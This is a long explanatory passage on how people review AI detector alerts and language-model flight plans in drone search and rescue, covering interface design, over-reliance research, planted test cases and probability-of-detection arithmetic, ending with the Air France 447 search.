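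The buttons also caused problems. In an early version they read "acknowledge" and "dismiss", and people tended to judge whether the explanation matched the picture instead of whether anyone should go and look. The final version had only two choices, one of which would take colleagues away from other work, and participants ignored 88 per cent of the alerts that the students had labelled ambiguous. They might have ignored fewer if they'd had a low-effort option in between, such as another drone pass.

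The experiment is unusual because its participants did this work for a living or close to it, but there were only eight of them. The students wrote the explanations by hand and decided which alerts deserved inspection, so a search coordinator might have marked some of the "mistakes" as correct. They also cropped the pictures to bring the object near the centre, so a full photograph would probably take longer than three or four seconds to inspect. Even at that pace, participants passed over a lot of promising objects.

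### How much detail to put on a search map

Wang's 2023 Virginia Tech dissertation, *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, studied the map a coordinator would use. Software estimated where a lost person might be, and 25 students used its output to assign four search teams to parts of the map, for up to five rounds. Each student worked with four maps. The table gives median ratings out of 7 and median times per round, which are assumed to be in minutes.

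| Map | What it showed | Felt understanding | Trust | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | Four circles around the starting point | 3.5 | 3.3 | 25 seconds |
| Shaded segments | One probability for each search segment | 5.5 | 5.0 | 24 seconds |
| Heat map | How probability varied within segments too | 5.8 | 5.2 | 25 seconds |
| Paths | Every simulated route the person might take | 5.0 | 5.3 | 34 seconds |

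More detail helped up to a point, after which the students felt they understood the model less well. The map of paths was the slowest. Students seemed to find the lost person in fewer rounds with it than with the rings, but the difference was not significant by the study's own test. The shaded segments required less mental effort than the paths, probably because students had to assign teams to segments and the map already showed one figure for each.

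Nine extra seconds would be too long for someone clearing alerts, but not for a coordinator choosing where to send four teams for the afternoon. She could start from the shaded segments and open the paths when two segments look equally good.

In Wang's second experiment, 38 participants new to search work chose how high a simulated drone should fly and how to check what it found. They could lower the drone for a small penalty or send people for a larger one. The most detailed display raised average trust to 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the least detailed, but it made no significant difference to participants' scores, workload or how often they followed the system's advice.

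The increase in trust is of doubtful value, because the drone's accuracy at any given height was the same whichever display people used. The extra detail also explained the flight path, while the most serious mistakes came from misjudging the object in the picture.

The participants were students and novices, which limits these results. Professionals would probably also take longer with a busier map, though practice may reduce the delay. Their trust ratings are more likely to differ, because a coordinator who knows the valley can see where the software's estimate is implausible and a student can't. Wang expects that experts may be slower to trust such a system. The first experiment also changed the map's format along with its level of detail, so the heat map may have done well partly because people find heat maps pleasant to look at.

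### Whether explanations prevent misplaced trust

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI's suggestion is wrong, as designers often hope. Their 1,626 participants, recruited online, either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

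On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation, which highlighted words that had influenced the AI, gave 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

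The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. When the AI flags a blurred patch on a hillside, a mistake is seldom obvious, so explanations are more likely to affect a drone reviewer the way they affected people judging the beer reviews.

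The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with those suggestions less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. People can doubt a suggestion without knowing the right answer. In a search, adding a line such as "also resembles wet rock" to low-confidence alerts might still prompt the operator to open the next frame, which would provide new evidence.

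This evidence comes from tasks with short texts, where participants learned after each review or question whether they had been right. Without that feedback, reviewers in a search would be even less likely to discover that a persuasive explanation was misleading them.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance and can increase it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. This is a good reason to keep the "why" line short.

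*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, while links to sources made people more likely to accept the correct ones and less likely to accept the incorrect ones. On a drone screen, the closest equivalent to a source link is the original photograph with the frames on either side. Stating uncertainty in words also reduced reliance on wrong answers, but the effect depended on the phrasing, so a team should test its warnings on its own reviewers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports that explanations can improve people's judgement when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the person's own.

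*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes remedies that get people to examine the evidence themselves from those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. A person reviewing photographs has the evidence in front of her, which people asking an AI about the news often don't, so the screen should give most of its space to the photographs. Better explanations may also fail to address why people rely on the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that people may rely on a system to avoid responsibility for a decision, and explaining a detector's reasoning will not change that.

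### Approving a plan that a language model wrote

Some systems go beyond marking pictures and write the whole flight plan. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one, described in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*. The operator states a goal by voice or by drawing on a map, and a language model turns it into instructions for three drones. Before the drones fly, the operator sees a short summary and the code they will run, and can open the model's reasoning. The designers call this "propose-and-confirm". If she rejects the plan and gives a reason, the model writes another.

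Ten drone operators, three of them novices, tried four ways of running a mission in ten simulated disaster scenes. One of the three drones mapped obstacles, another searched for survivors, and the third relayed radio signals. A mission failed if any drone hit something, lost contact or entered a zone of strong wind.

| Method | Successful missions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Operators wrote the code themselves | 87% | 1,295 seconds |
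| Language model alone, without the added search knowledge | 11% | 393 seconds |
| Full system, with nobody checking the plan | 62% | 387 seconds |
| Full system, with an operator checking the plan | 94% | 463 seconds |

The check added 76 seconds and cut failures from 38 to 6 per cent. Dividing that 0.32 drop by the 1.27 minutes of delay gives about 0.25. Under the earlier test for delays, the check is therefore worthwhile unless each minute of delay does more than a quarter as much harm as a failed mission. Even in a cardiac arrest, a minute of delay does much less harm than that.

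It is less clear what the operators were checking. Without a check, half of the failures came from wind zones, which appeared at random at least a minute into the mission. Nobody could have found those by reading the plan's reasoning or code. An operator could avoid them only by knowing something the plan left out. Ji and colleagues' example of a correction is "Avoid the northwest quadrant", given after a weather alert. If operators had caught everything except the wind, 19 per cent of missions would still have failed. The check would still have been worthwhile in most searches, but the result supports showing live weather beside the plan more than it supports showing the reasoning.

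Ji and colleagues report that the model successfully replanned in 97 per cent of the cases that operators flagged. They do not report how many bad plans the operators approved, or whether anyone opened the reasoning or read the code. Their workload findings conflict. The average score in the results table is 28.3 with the check and 42.8 without it, but they write in the text that the check raised it from 28.3 to 42.8.

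At an ordinary reading speed, an operator can read about 300 words in 76 seconds. That is enough time to read a summary of the plan, and perhaps a page of reasoning, but nobody can trace a program that coordinates three drones that quickly. Many rescuers can't read code at all, so the third panel offers them only reassurance, though it can later help an engineer find out what went wrong.

The stated reasoning is weak evidence that the plan is sound, so a convincing argument should not make the operator more willing to approve it. The same model writes both, so if it has placed a building in the wrong valley, the reasoning will probably contain the same mistake and look consistent. The system also gives the model a worked example to imitate, which encourages a tidy argument whether the plan is good or bad. In the CAIRN swarm, a language model gave reasons for calling the same blue bicycle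 relevant in one answer and irrelevant in another. The reasoning is still worth keeping available on demand, because it can reveal an error when it contains a claim the operator knows is false, such as "the bridge is open".

The operator may also approve something different from what she read, because she will mostly have read the summary, while the drones run the code. Ji and colleagues claim that sending the approved code straight to the drones removes the risk of language-model errors during execution. This stops the model from changing the plan after approval, but any mistake already in the code still reaches the drones.

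A better screen would use ordinary, tested software to run the proposed code in a simulator and draw each drone's route on a map, along with the current wind and the other aircraft. It would also show the lowest height above the ground, the battery left on return and any area that nobody would search. The operator can check these in a minute without knowing how the model arrived at the plan. The simulator will miss hazards that are not in its map, so she will need her own knowledge of the valley to spot them.

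### One alert on a bad screen and a good one

A 58-year-old woman has been missing since morning in a valley of boulders and birch trees. She has a dark green jacket and a blue rucksack. At 16:38, in fading light, the detector marks a bluish patch beside a boulder and scores it 0.8. A reviewer opens the alert at 16:41, and the drone has to turn back at 16:52. The team has tested its detector in daylight but never at dusk.

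| Item | Bad screen | Good screen | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | A tight crop with a thick red box | The patch and the ground around it, a key to hide the box, and the frames before and after | She can judge size and shape, and another angle is new evidence |
| Missing person | On another page | "Dark green jacket, blue rucksack" beside the picture | She doesn't have to rely on memory after hundreds of alerts |
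| Place and time | "Alert 212" | A map with all teams, and "taken 16:38, 3 minutes ago" | She can rule out a rescuer and knows how old the picture is |
| Why flagged | "The colour and sheltered position strongly suggest a hiker resting out of the wind" | "Blue patch, about 40 cm across. Also resembles wet rock" | She can check a measurement against the picture, while a story mainly invites agreement |
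| Reliability | "PERSON 80%" | "Possible. In daylight about 1 in 500 alerts like this is a person. No figure for this light" | 80 per cent was true only of the daylight test |
| Limits | Nothing | "Light below tested level since 16:20. No alert does not mean nobody is there" | The warning also covers photographs that produced no alert |
| Time left | A countdown from 30 seconds | "Drone turns back at 16:52. If you don't answer, this goes to a second reviewer" | She knows the real deadline and what silence will do |
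| Actions | "Send team" and "Dismiss" | "Ask a second reviewer", "Second drone pass, 3 minutes", "Call the coordinator", "Dismiss, can be recovered" | She can respond to doubt without risking a team or losing the alert |

With the bad screen, the reviewer has half a minute to choose between sending people into a boulder field at dusk and discarding what might be the only sign of the missing woman. The reviewer sends them if she believes the 80 per cent figure, but she probably presses "Dismiss" if she has already seen thirty alerts marked "PERSON 80%" that turned out to be rocks.

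With the good screen, she hides the box and opens the previous frame, where the patch has a straight edge that could be a strap or a crack in the rock. The drone has eleven minutes left and a second pass takes three, so she orders one from a lower height that the team has tested. If the new pictures show a rucksack, she calls the coordinator, who decides whether anyone goes in before dark. If they show wet rock, she dismisses the alert, but she still knows from the warning about the light that someone has to check the photographs taken since 16:20 by eye.

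## Checking alerts, and testing whether the checks work

A team can turn the reviewer's steps in the boulder-field example into a standing procedure, so that the checks don't depend on who is reviewing. The team then has to test the procedure, because a reviewer can complete every step and still agree with everything the detector marks.

### From an alert to a decision

A reader first looks quickly at the marked patch and the ground around it. Most alerts turn out to be a rock or a bush, and the check ends there. If the patch could be a person or something a person dropped, she gets a second view from the neighbouring frames, another drone pass or a different sensor. Before a costly or dangerous action, a second reader judges the pictures without knowing her answer. Whoever has authority over that action then decides whether to take it, and the software records what each person saw, what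 they answered and when.

The second view comes before the second reader, who could otherwise only reinterpret the same pixels. A different sensor is often better than a different angle. A shadow shaped like a leg may look much the same from ten metres to the left, but a thermal camera won't show it as warm. (A stone that has been in the sun all afternoon might fool the thermal camera instead.)

| Step | Typical time | When the team can skip it |
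|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 5 seconds | When a rule set in advance lets the drone take a closer look by itself |
| Second view | 20 seconds for other frames, 3 minutes for a drone pass | When the first picture is unmistakable, or the delay would do more harm than a wasted trip |
| Second reader | About a minute, plus the time to reach them | When the next action is cheap and easy to reverse, or someone is in immediate danger |
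| Decision | Depends on the action | Never, though a person can approve some actions in advance |
| Record | Almost none if the software does it | Never, though notes can wait until the casualty is safe |

In the earlier example, 8,000 photographs produced 5,122 alerts, about seven hours' work. Suppose 1 per cent of the alerts, or 51, pass the quick look. Opening the neighbouring frames for these takes 17 minutes, and if five still look promising, revisiting them with the drone takes another 15. The careful steps add little time because few alerts reach them.

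### What people can see that detectors miss

These checks are only useful if people notice things that the detector doesn't. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) asked online workers to find partly hidden people in drone photographs taken from 10 to 90 metres away. The workers did worse as distance and cover increased. The researchers also trained detectors on the same collection, and these did very poorly when the person was more than 10 metres away and less than half visible.

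Russell Bernal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people beat detectors at finding someone from the air, but they didn't make that comparison themselves. In the trial by Gotovac and colleagues, the detector did better than the participants. It was best at spotting people in the open, including one whose clothes matched the surroundings so closely that only 12 per cent of unaided participants found them. The researchers illustrate three of the detector's misses, two of which were people partly behind cover. People and detectors may therefore miss different targets, which is the main reason to combine them.

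The online workers took about 18 seconds to search a picture covering 2,500 square metres. At that pace, one person could search pictures of all 183 hectares at Monviso in under four hours. But the workers knew that every picture contained someone, and the researchers rejected careless work. Someone reading pictures in a real search would take longer over the empty ones and probably miss more people.

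### Making people think before they agree

Designers sometimes add a step, called a cognitive forcing function, that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these with 199 online workers in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The workers looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some workers saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

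| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The overall score hardly changed. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, so the forcing steps probably made people doubt good suggestions too. In a search, the same doubt could lead someone checking alerts to dismiss the only real one.

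The three steps worked about equally well, and people rated them as more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so how much operators enjoy a check is a poor guide to how well it works. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

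Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. A rescue team should probably save these steps for alerts that could lead to an action with serious consequences. Even a 30-second wait on each of the 5,122 alerts would add about 43 hours.

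Asking for a person's judgement first is also harder in a search than in the meal experiment, because an alert reveals the detector's answer. A person can judge independently only if they see the photograph before the detector's marks appear.

### Why two readers of the same alert are not independent

One photograph in the trial by Gotovac and colleagues showed two people, but the detector marked only one of them. Of the participants who saw the marks, 19 per cent found the other person, compared with 44 per cent of those who saw the photograph without marks.

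If two people read that photograph separately and both see the marks, the chance that at least one finds the unmarked person is 1 − 0.81², or 34 per cent. If neither sees the marks, it is 1 − 0.56², or 69 per cent. Even a single reader without the marks does better, at 44 per cent, than two with them. These figures are very rough because they come from one person in one photograph, but the likely cause, that the marks draw both readers' attention to the same place, applies widely.

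Two readers can also both accept the same false alert. Suppose each reader accepts 20 per cent of false alerts. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same false alert only 4 per cent of the time. But suppose a fifth of the false alerts look very like a person, and each reader accepts 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Each reader still accepts 20 per cent overall, but both now accept the same false alert about 13 per cent of the time. The coordinator then hears that two people agree, even though both may have mistaken the same rock for a person.

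The detector isn't independent of the readers either, because it examines the same picture. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes research in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

The second reader should therefore get the photographs without the first reader's answer, the box or the score. A few ordinary photographs should be mixed in, so that being asked doesn't itself suggest there is something to find. The question should be "What can you see here?" rather than "Is this the helmet?" A colleague looking over the first reader's shoulder doesn't provide this check.

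The team also has to decide what to do when the readers disagree. Suppose each of two readers accepts 70 per cent of real targets and their mistakes are unrelated. If the team acts only when both accept, it keeps 49 per cent of the real targets, fewer than a single reader would. If it acts when either accepts, it keeps 91 per cent but follows up more false alarms. So when the readers disagree, the team should usually make another drone pass, which takes little effort and may settle it.

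### Unmarked photographs, short shifts and practice

A second reader only checks what someone has already noticed, so somebody also has to open photographs without alerts. Suppose 4,000 of the 8,000 photographs have no alerts, and two of those show the missing person. A reader who opens 200 of the 4,000 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of the two. Because people overlook some targets, her chance of finding the person is only six or seven per cent.

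Reviewing randomly chosen photographs is a poor way to find the missing person, but it can reveal a failing detector if reviewers spot teammates or tents that the detector missed. To find the person, reviewers should start with photographs of likely places, such as stream beds and the foot of cliffs. The team can reserve part of the review time for random photographs, because the detector's performance on a hand-picked set shows little about how it performs on the rest.

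Readers also get tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, describes a study of airport X-ray screeners with a high workload. Their detection rate dropped by 2 per cent after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, reports that the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of this work at a time, but that little is known about how performance changes over time and many airports would find longer periods practical. Twenty minutes is a sensible starting point for a rescue team, but the team's own test results may justify a different limit.

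Readers should also practise without the detector and see the correct answers afterwards. This may keep them in the habit of searching a whole picture, though none of the experiments described here tested that. This practice also gives the team the unaided results it needs for comparison.

| Check | Cost in time | How operators may react |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the marks | 67 hours for all 8,000 photographs at 30 seconds each, so only practical for a few | They may find it cumbersome |
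| Independent second reader | About a minute for each costly action | The first reader may feel distrusted unless it applies to everyone |
| Random review of unmarked photographs | 100 minutes for 200 | It is dull and nearly always finds nothing |
| 20-minute shifts | About 20 handovers in seven hours of checking alerts | Readers may welcome the break, but a small team may lack replacements |
| Practice without the detector | 10 minutes for 20 photographs, plus feedback | It can feel like an exam |

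The experiments support only the first of these reactions. The others are guesses, and a team can easily ask its own members.

### Planting targets, as airports do

A team can test whether these checks work by mixing cases with known answers in with the real ones. Airports already do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the item and then reveals the answer.

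Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests by 728 screeners at a European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software planted items in 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted items also tended to do better in the covert tests. But screeners overall found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones, so a team should expect planted tests to overstate how well its readers perform.

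Poor images may be part of the reason. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate such images for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and 34 per cent showed visible flaws or an unrealistic scenario. A rescue team can avoid some of these problems by planting whole photographs from its test flights instead of pasting people into pictures. It should also replace the photographs regularly, or readers will learn to recognise them.

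The team needs several kinds of planted case, because a reader may be good at one and poor at another.

| What the team plants | What it records | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer whom the detector marked | How many real alerts readers dismiss | Readers no longer take alerts seriously |
| A convincing wrong alert, such as a blue bag | How many wrong alerts readers accept | Readers approve alerts without checking them |
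| A volunteer whom the detector missed | How many unmarked people readers find | Readers look only where the detector tells them to |

The software should also record how long each answer takes and whether the reader opened another frame. Hart, Banks and colleagues note in *Understanding human decision-making when controlling UAVs in a search and rescue application* that researchers had paid little attention to how the person reading a drone's pictures makes decisions. A team will therefore probably have to work out for itself what decision time is normal.

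Planting cases during a real search is risky because someone might send a crew to find a person who isn't there. The software has to reveal each planted case as soon as the reader answers, before anyone can act on it. A team that can't guarantee this should plant cases only in exercises. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted item. When rescue software reports that an image wasn't a test, it should also make clear that the image may still show a real person.

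### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose a team plants 30 wrong alerts and its readers reject them all. If their true error rate is p, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest error rate that fits this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095**

Readers with a perfect score on 30 cases could therefore still accept almost one wrong alert in ten. A single error would raise the limit to about 15 per cent. When there are no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so it falls to 5 per cent with about 60 cases and to 1 per cent with about 300.

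The same shortcut works for the random review. If a reader finds nobody in 200 unmarked photographs, up to 3/200 (1.5 per cent) of all the unmarked photographs could still show someone she would have spotted. That is 60 of the 4,000, far more than the two that matter.

These limits apply separately to each kind of case, so a team can't use 30 rejected wrong alerts to estimate how often readers find people the AI did not mark. The planted cases also have to resemble the cases the team will face, and they have to vary, because 30 pictures of the same blue bag amount to little more than one test.

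Comparing individual readers takes more cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reasonably consistent ranking, but they recommend more if a poor score has consequences for the screener. When most screeners scored around 90 per cent, even this basic consistency took up to 189 images. A volunteer team will seldom manage that many, but it may still notice large differences between readers, such as those in the trial by Gotovac and colleagues, where some participants found every target and others found fewer than a fifth.

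Targets should also be rare in the test, because people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. If 3 per cent of the photographs contain an unmarked volunteer, a reader has to check 1,000 photographs to see 30 volunteers. That takes over eight hours at 30 seconds per photograph, so a team will probably have to spread the test over a season of exercises.

### The person, the system and both together

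Planted cases show whether readers catch mistakes, but the team also needs to know whether readers and the detector work better together than either does alone. It can divide a set of test photographs among readers so that one person reads each photograph with the detector's marks and another reads it without them. It then runs the detector alone on the same set and compares recall, false alarms and time.

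The Croatian trial made this comparison in four simulated searches, but the combined result doesn't show how much they differed. With the detector's marks, participants' recall rose from 54 to 72 per cent in the search at Popovo polje but fell from 76 to 63 per cent in the rocky terrain at Stolac. Gotovac and colleagues suggest that people at Stolac concentrated on the marks and neglected the rest of the picture. Different people did the aided and unaided searches, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, a team that tested only at Popovo polje would have no warning that the marks might lower recall elsewhere.

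Marks also reduced the average search time from 1,495 to 1,110 seconds, but the precision of participants' own reports fell from 53 to 46 per cent. The paper concludes that precision improved, which contradicts its results.

Studies in other fields have found similar problems when people work with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

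When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than using the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

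These averages don't justify removing people from a search. In most of the experiments, the AI alone could give a complete answer, but a detector with thousands of false alarms can't decide where to send a crew. The comparison also slightly understates how well the combinations of people and AI did, because it uses the better of two measured scores as the baseline, and that score is sometimes higher only by chance. But a coordinator shouldn't assume that adding a person to a good system always improves it.

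*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same evidence and reaches a less pessimistic conclusion, arguing that people need feedback to learn how to work with an AI. If that is right, planted cases could improve readers' work as well as measure it, provided readers are told how they did on each one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with newer experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). They tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. AI agents selected the studies for the analysis and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so even if they found no errors, the error rate could be almost 10 per cent.

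Dividing the work between the detector and people also makes sense in a search, although there is still little evidence for it. The detector could rank photographs of open ground, where the team has measured good recall, while people read those of boulders and forest edges without its help. The team could then compare this with having readers check every alert.

### Signs that people have lost control

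Few teams can run such tests every week, but the ordinary log can show when something may be wrong.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| People accept nearly every proposal | The proposals are good | Plant some convincing wrong ones |
| Approvals take a second or two | The cases are obvious | See whether anyone opened another frame |
| Nobody overrides the system | It made no mistakes | Compare with its error rate in tests |
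| Nobody finds anything outside the alerts | There was nothing else to find | Look for unmarked teammates in the photographs |

Readers should dismiss most raw alerts in a search, so the first sign applies to later proposals, such as drone moves or requests to send a crew. The team can calculate how many overrides to expect. If 5 per cent of the system's proposals were wrong in tests, 100 proposals should include about five that someone ought to reject. The chance that all 100 were right is 0.6 per cent, so if the log shows no overrides, people are very probably approving mistakes.

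A coordinator should test operators by planting ten convincing wrong alerts at the next exercise. This is better than setting a quota for overrides, which operators could meet by rejecting good alerts. If operators reject all ten, the true rate at which they accept such wrong alerts could still be as high as 26 per cent. If they accept four, the coordinator should stop counting their approval as a safeguard, and should not rely on it to send a crew onto dangerous ground until the team has fixed the problem and tested again.

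## Marking an area as searched and ending a search

Planted alerts test how operators respond when the detector flags something. If it flags nothing, the coordinator may mark the area as searched and send the teams elsewhere, and may eventually call off the whole search. These are two of the gravest decisions in a search, because if she is wrong, someone who is still alive gets no help.

### What an empty search is worth

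Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the missing person is in a certain zone, and a drone photographs the zone but the detector raises no alert. That chance should then fall by an amount that depends on the probability of detection. The National Search and Rescue Committee's *Land Search and Rescue Addendum* (2011), a US guide, treats this probability as the chance of detecting the target if it is in the area.

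Imagine 1,000 searches like this one. The person is in the zone in 600 of them, and with a probability of detection of 0.891 the searchers find 535 and miss 65. In the other 400 the person is somewhere else. So 465 searches end without a find, and in 65 of those, or 14 per cent, the person is in the zone after all. If p is the chance beforehand and d the probability of detection,

**chance after an empty search = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)**

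The numerator is the chance that the person is in the area and the search missed them, and the denominator is the chance that the search finds nobody for any reason.

The 0.891 is the best daylight recall in *AegisBench*. One of its detectors had a recall of about 0.003 on real night photographs. At that recall, the chance stays at 60 per cent, because the flight gave the coordinator almost no information.

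| Zone | Before the flight | Afterwards, if d is 0.891 | Afterwards, if d is 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (scanned, no alerts) | 60% | 14% | 60% |
| B (not scanned) | 25% | 54% | 25% |
| C (not scanned) | 15% | 32% | 15% |

A coordinator who uses the daylight figure for a night flight will send her next team to zone B. If that team finds 80 per cent of the people in any zone it searches, it has a 20 per cent chance of success there, compared with 48 per cent in zone A.

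### Why recall is not the probability of detection

Recall per image counts only people who are visible in the photographs. The probability of detection for an area also depends on the ground that the camera never saw and on reviewers who dismiss a real alert. A rough estimate multiplies three figures:

**d = share of the ground the camera could see × chance that the detector flags a visible person at least once × chance that a reviewer accepts the alert**

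With 70, 80 and 85 per cent, d is about 0.48, and an empty search lowers the chance that the person is in the area from 60 per cent to 44, rather than to 14. Even 44 per cent is probably too low. Lost people tend to seek shelter, so more than 30 per cent of them may be on the 30 per cent of the ground that the camera couldn't see.

A recall figure can also be out of date by the next outing. For *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues photographed 28 people on Učka mountain in Croatia and trained a detector on the pictures. Its recall was 95 per cent where each pixel covered 2 to 2.5 centimetres of ground. Three months later, they used the detector's recall figures to steer drones searching for 78 volunteers on the same mountain. At the same resolution, recall in the three missions was 68, 37 and 38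 per cent. In the formula, a d of 0.953 would lower a 60 per cent chance to 7 per cent, while a d of 0.37 would lower it only to 49 per cent.

The third mission had only seven labelled people, so its 38 per cent means little. The researchers partly attributed the drop to the first set of pictures, most of which showed people grouped on one path. They could check the predicted search success on only one of the five flights, because they could not identify individual volunteers well enough on the others. On that flight, the predictions and the detections rose in a similar way. A drone that passes over someone several times can have a better chance of finding them than its recall per image suggests.

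### Repeated views, shared blind spots and people who move

*Multipass Target Search in Natural Environments* models how searching an area a second or third time helps. It gives the chance of detecting someone in an area as 1 − e^(−t/τ), where t is the time spent searching and τ is a constant that is larger when detection is slower. A search of length τ finds 63 per cent of the people there. Doubling the time raises that to 86 per cent and tripling it to 95, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

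The formula assumes that every extra minute gives the detector another independent chance to find the missing person, which isn't true if the detector can't pick her out at all. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of that, perhaps because she is lying down in a brown jacket, and that otherwise the detector finds her 89.1 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such searches, she is in the zone 600 times, and in 180 of those the detector can't pick her out. However often the drone flies, it won't find her in those 180 searches or in the 400 in which she is elsewhere. One empty flight lowers the chance that she is in the zone from 60 per cent to 36, but even a hundred can't lower it below 180 in 580, or 31 per cent. A dog team might lower it further, since dogs search by scent.

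When a search of the most likely place finds nothing, the coordinator should lower both the estimated chance that the missing person is there and their confidence in the detector. Of the 1,000 searches, the detector is blind to her in 300, all of which come up empty. It works in the other 700, of which about 326 come up empty. One empty flight therefore raises the chance that the detector is blind to her from 30 per cent to 48 per cent.

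A missing person may also move between searches. If the drone scans the eastern half of a valley in the morning and the western half in the afternoon, even a perfect detector will miss someone who walks from west to east at noon. Suppose a search that found nothing has just lowered the chance that the person is in a zone to 14 per cent, and in any hour there is a 10 per cent chance that the person crosses the zone's boundary, in either direction. An hour later, the chance that the person is in the zone is back up to about 21 per cent, so a "searched" label needs a time on it. Software can account for movement by giving a probability to each possible route instead of each fixed point, as analysts did with drifting debris in the search for Air France flight 447.

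### The search for Air France 447

The airliner disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and all 228 people on board died. Its last reported position and last message placed the wreck within 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) of a known point. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon that was supposed to emit sound under water. Crews on two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days, mostly along the planned route, and heard nothing.

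The French accident investigators, the BEA, then used sonar to search an area that the ships had not covered. In 2010 they searched a rectangle that oceanographers had worked out by tracing bodies and debris back along the currents, and that supposedly had a 95 per cent chance of containing the wreck. They found nothing in either area, and asked a group of search analysts to start again using all the evidence.

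In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they drew a starting map from three sources: an even spread over the whole circle (weighted 35 per cent), the distances in earlier crashes (35 per cent) and the drift of the bodies (30 per cent). They represented the map as 75,000 possible wreck positions. For each unsuccessful search, they used the same arithmetic as for zones A, B and C, reducing the probability of every position according to how likely that search would have been to find a wreck there, then rescaling the total to 100 per cent.

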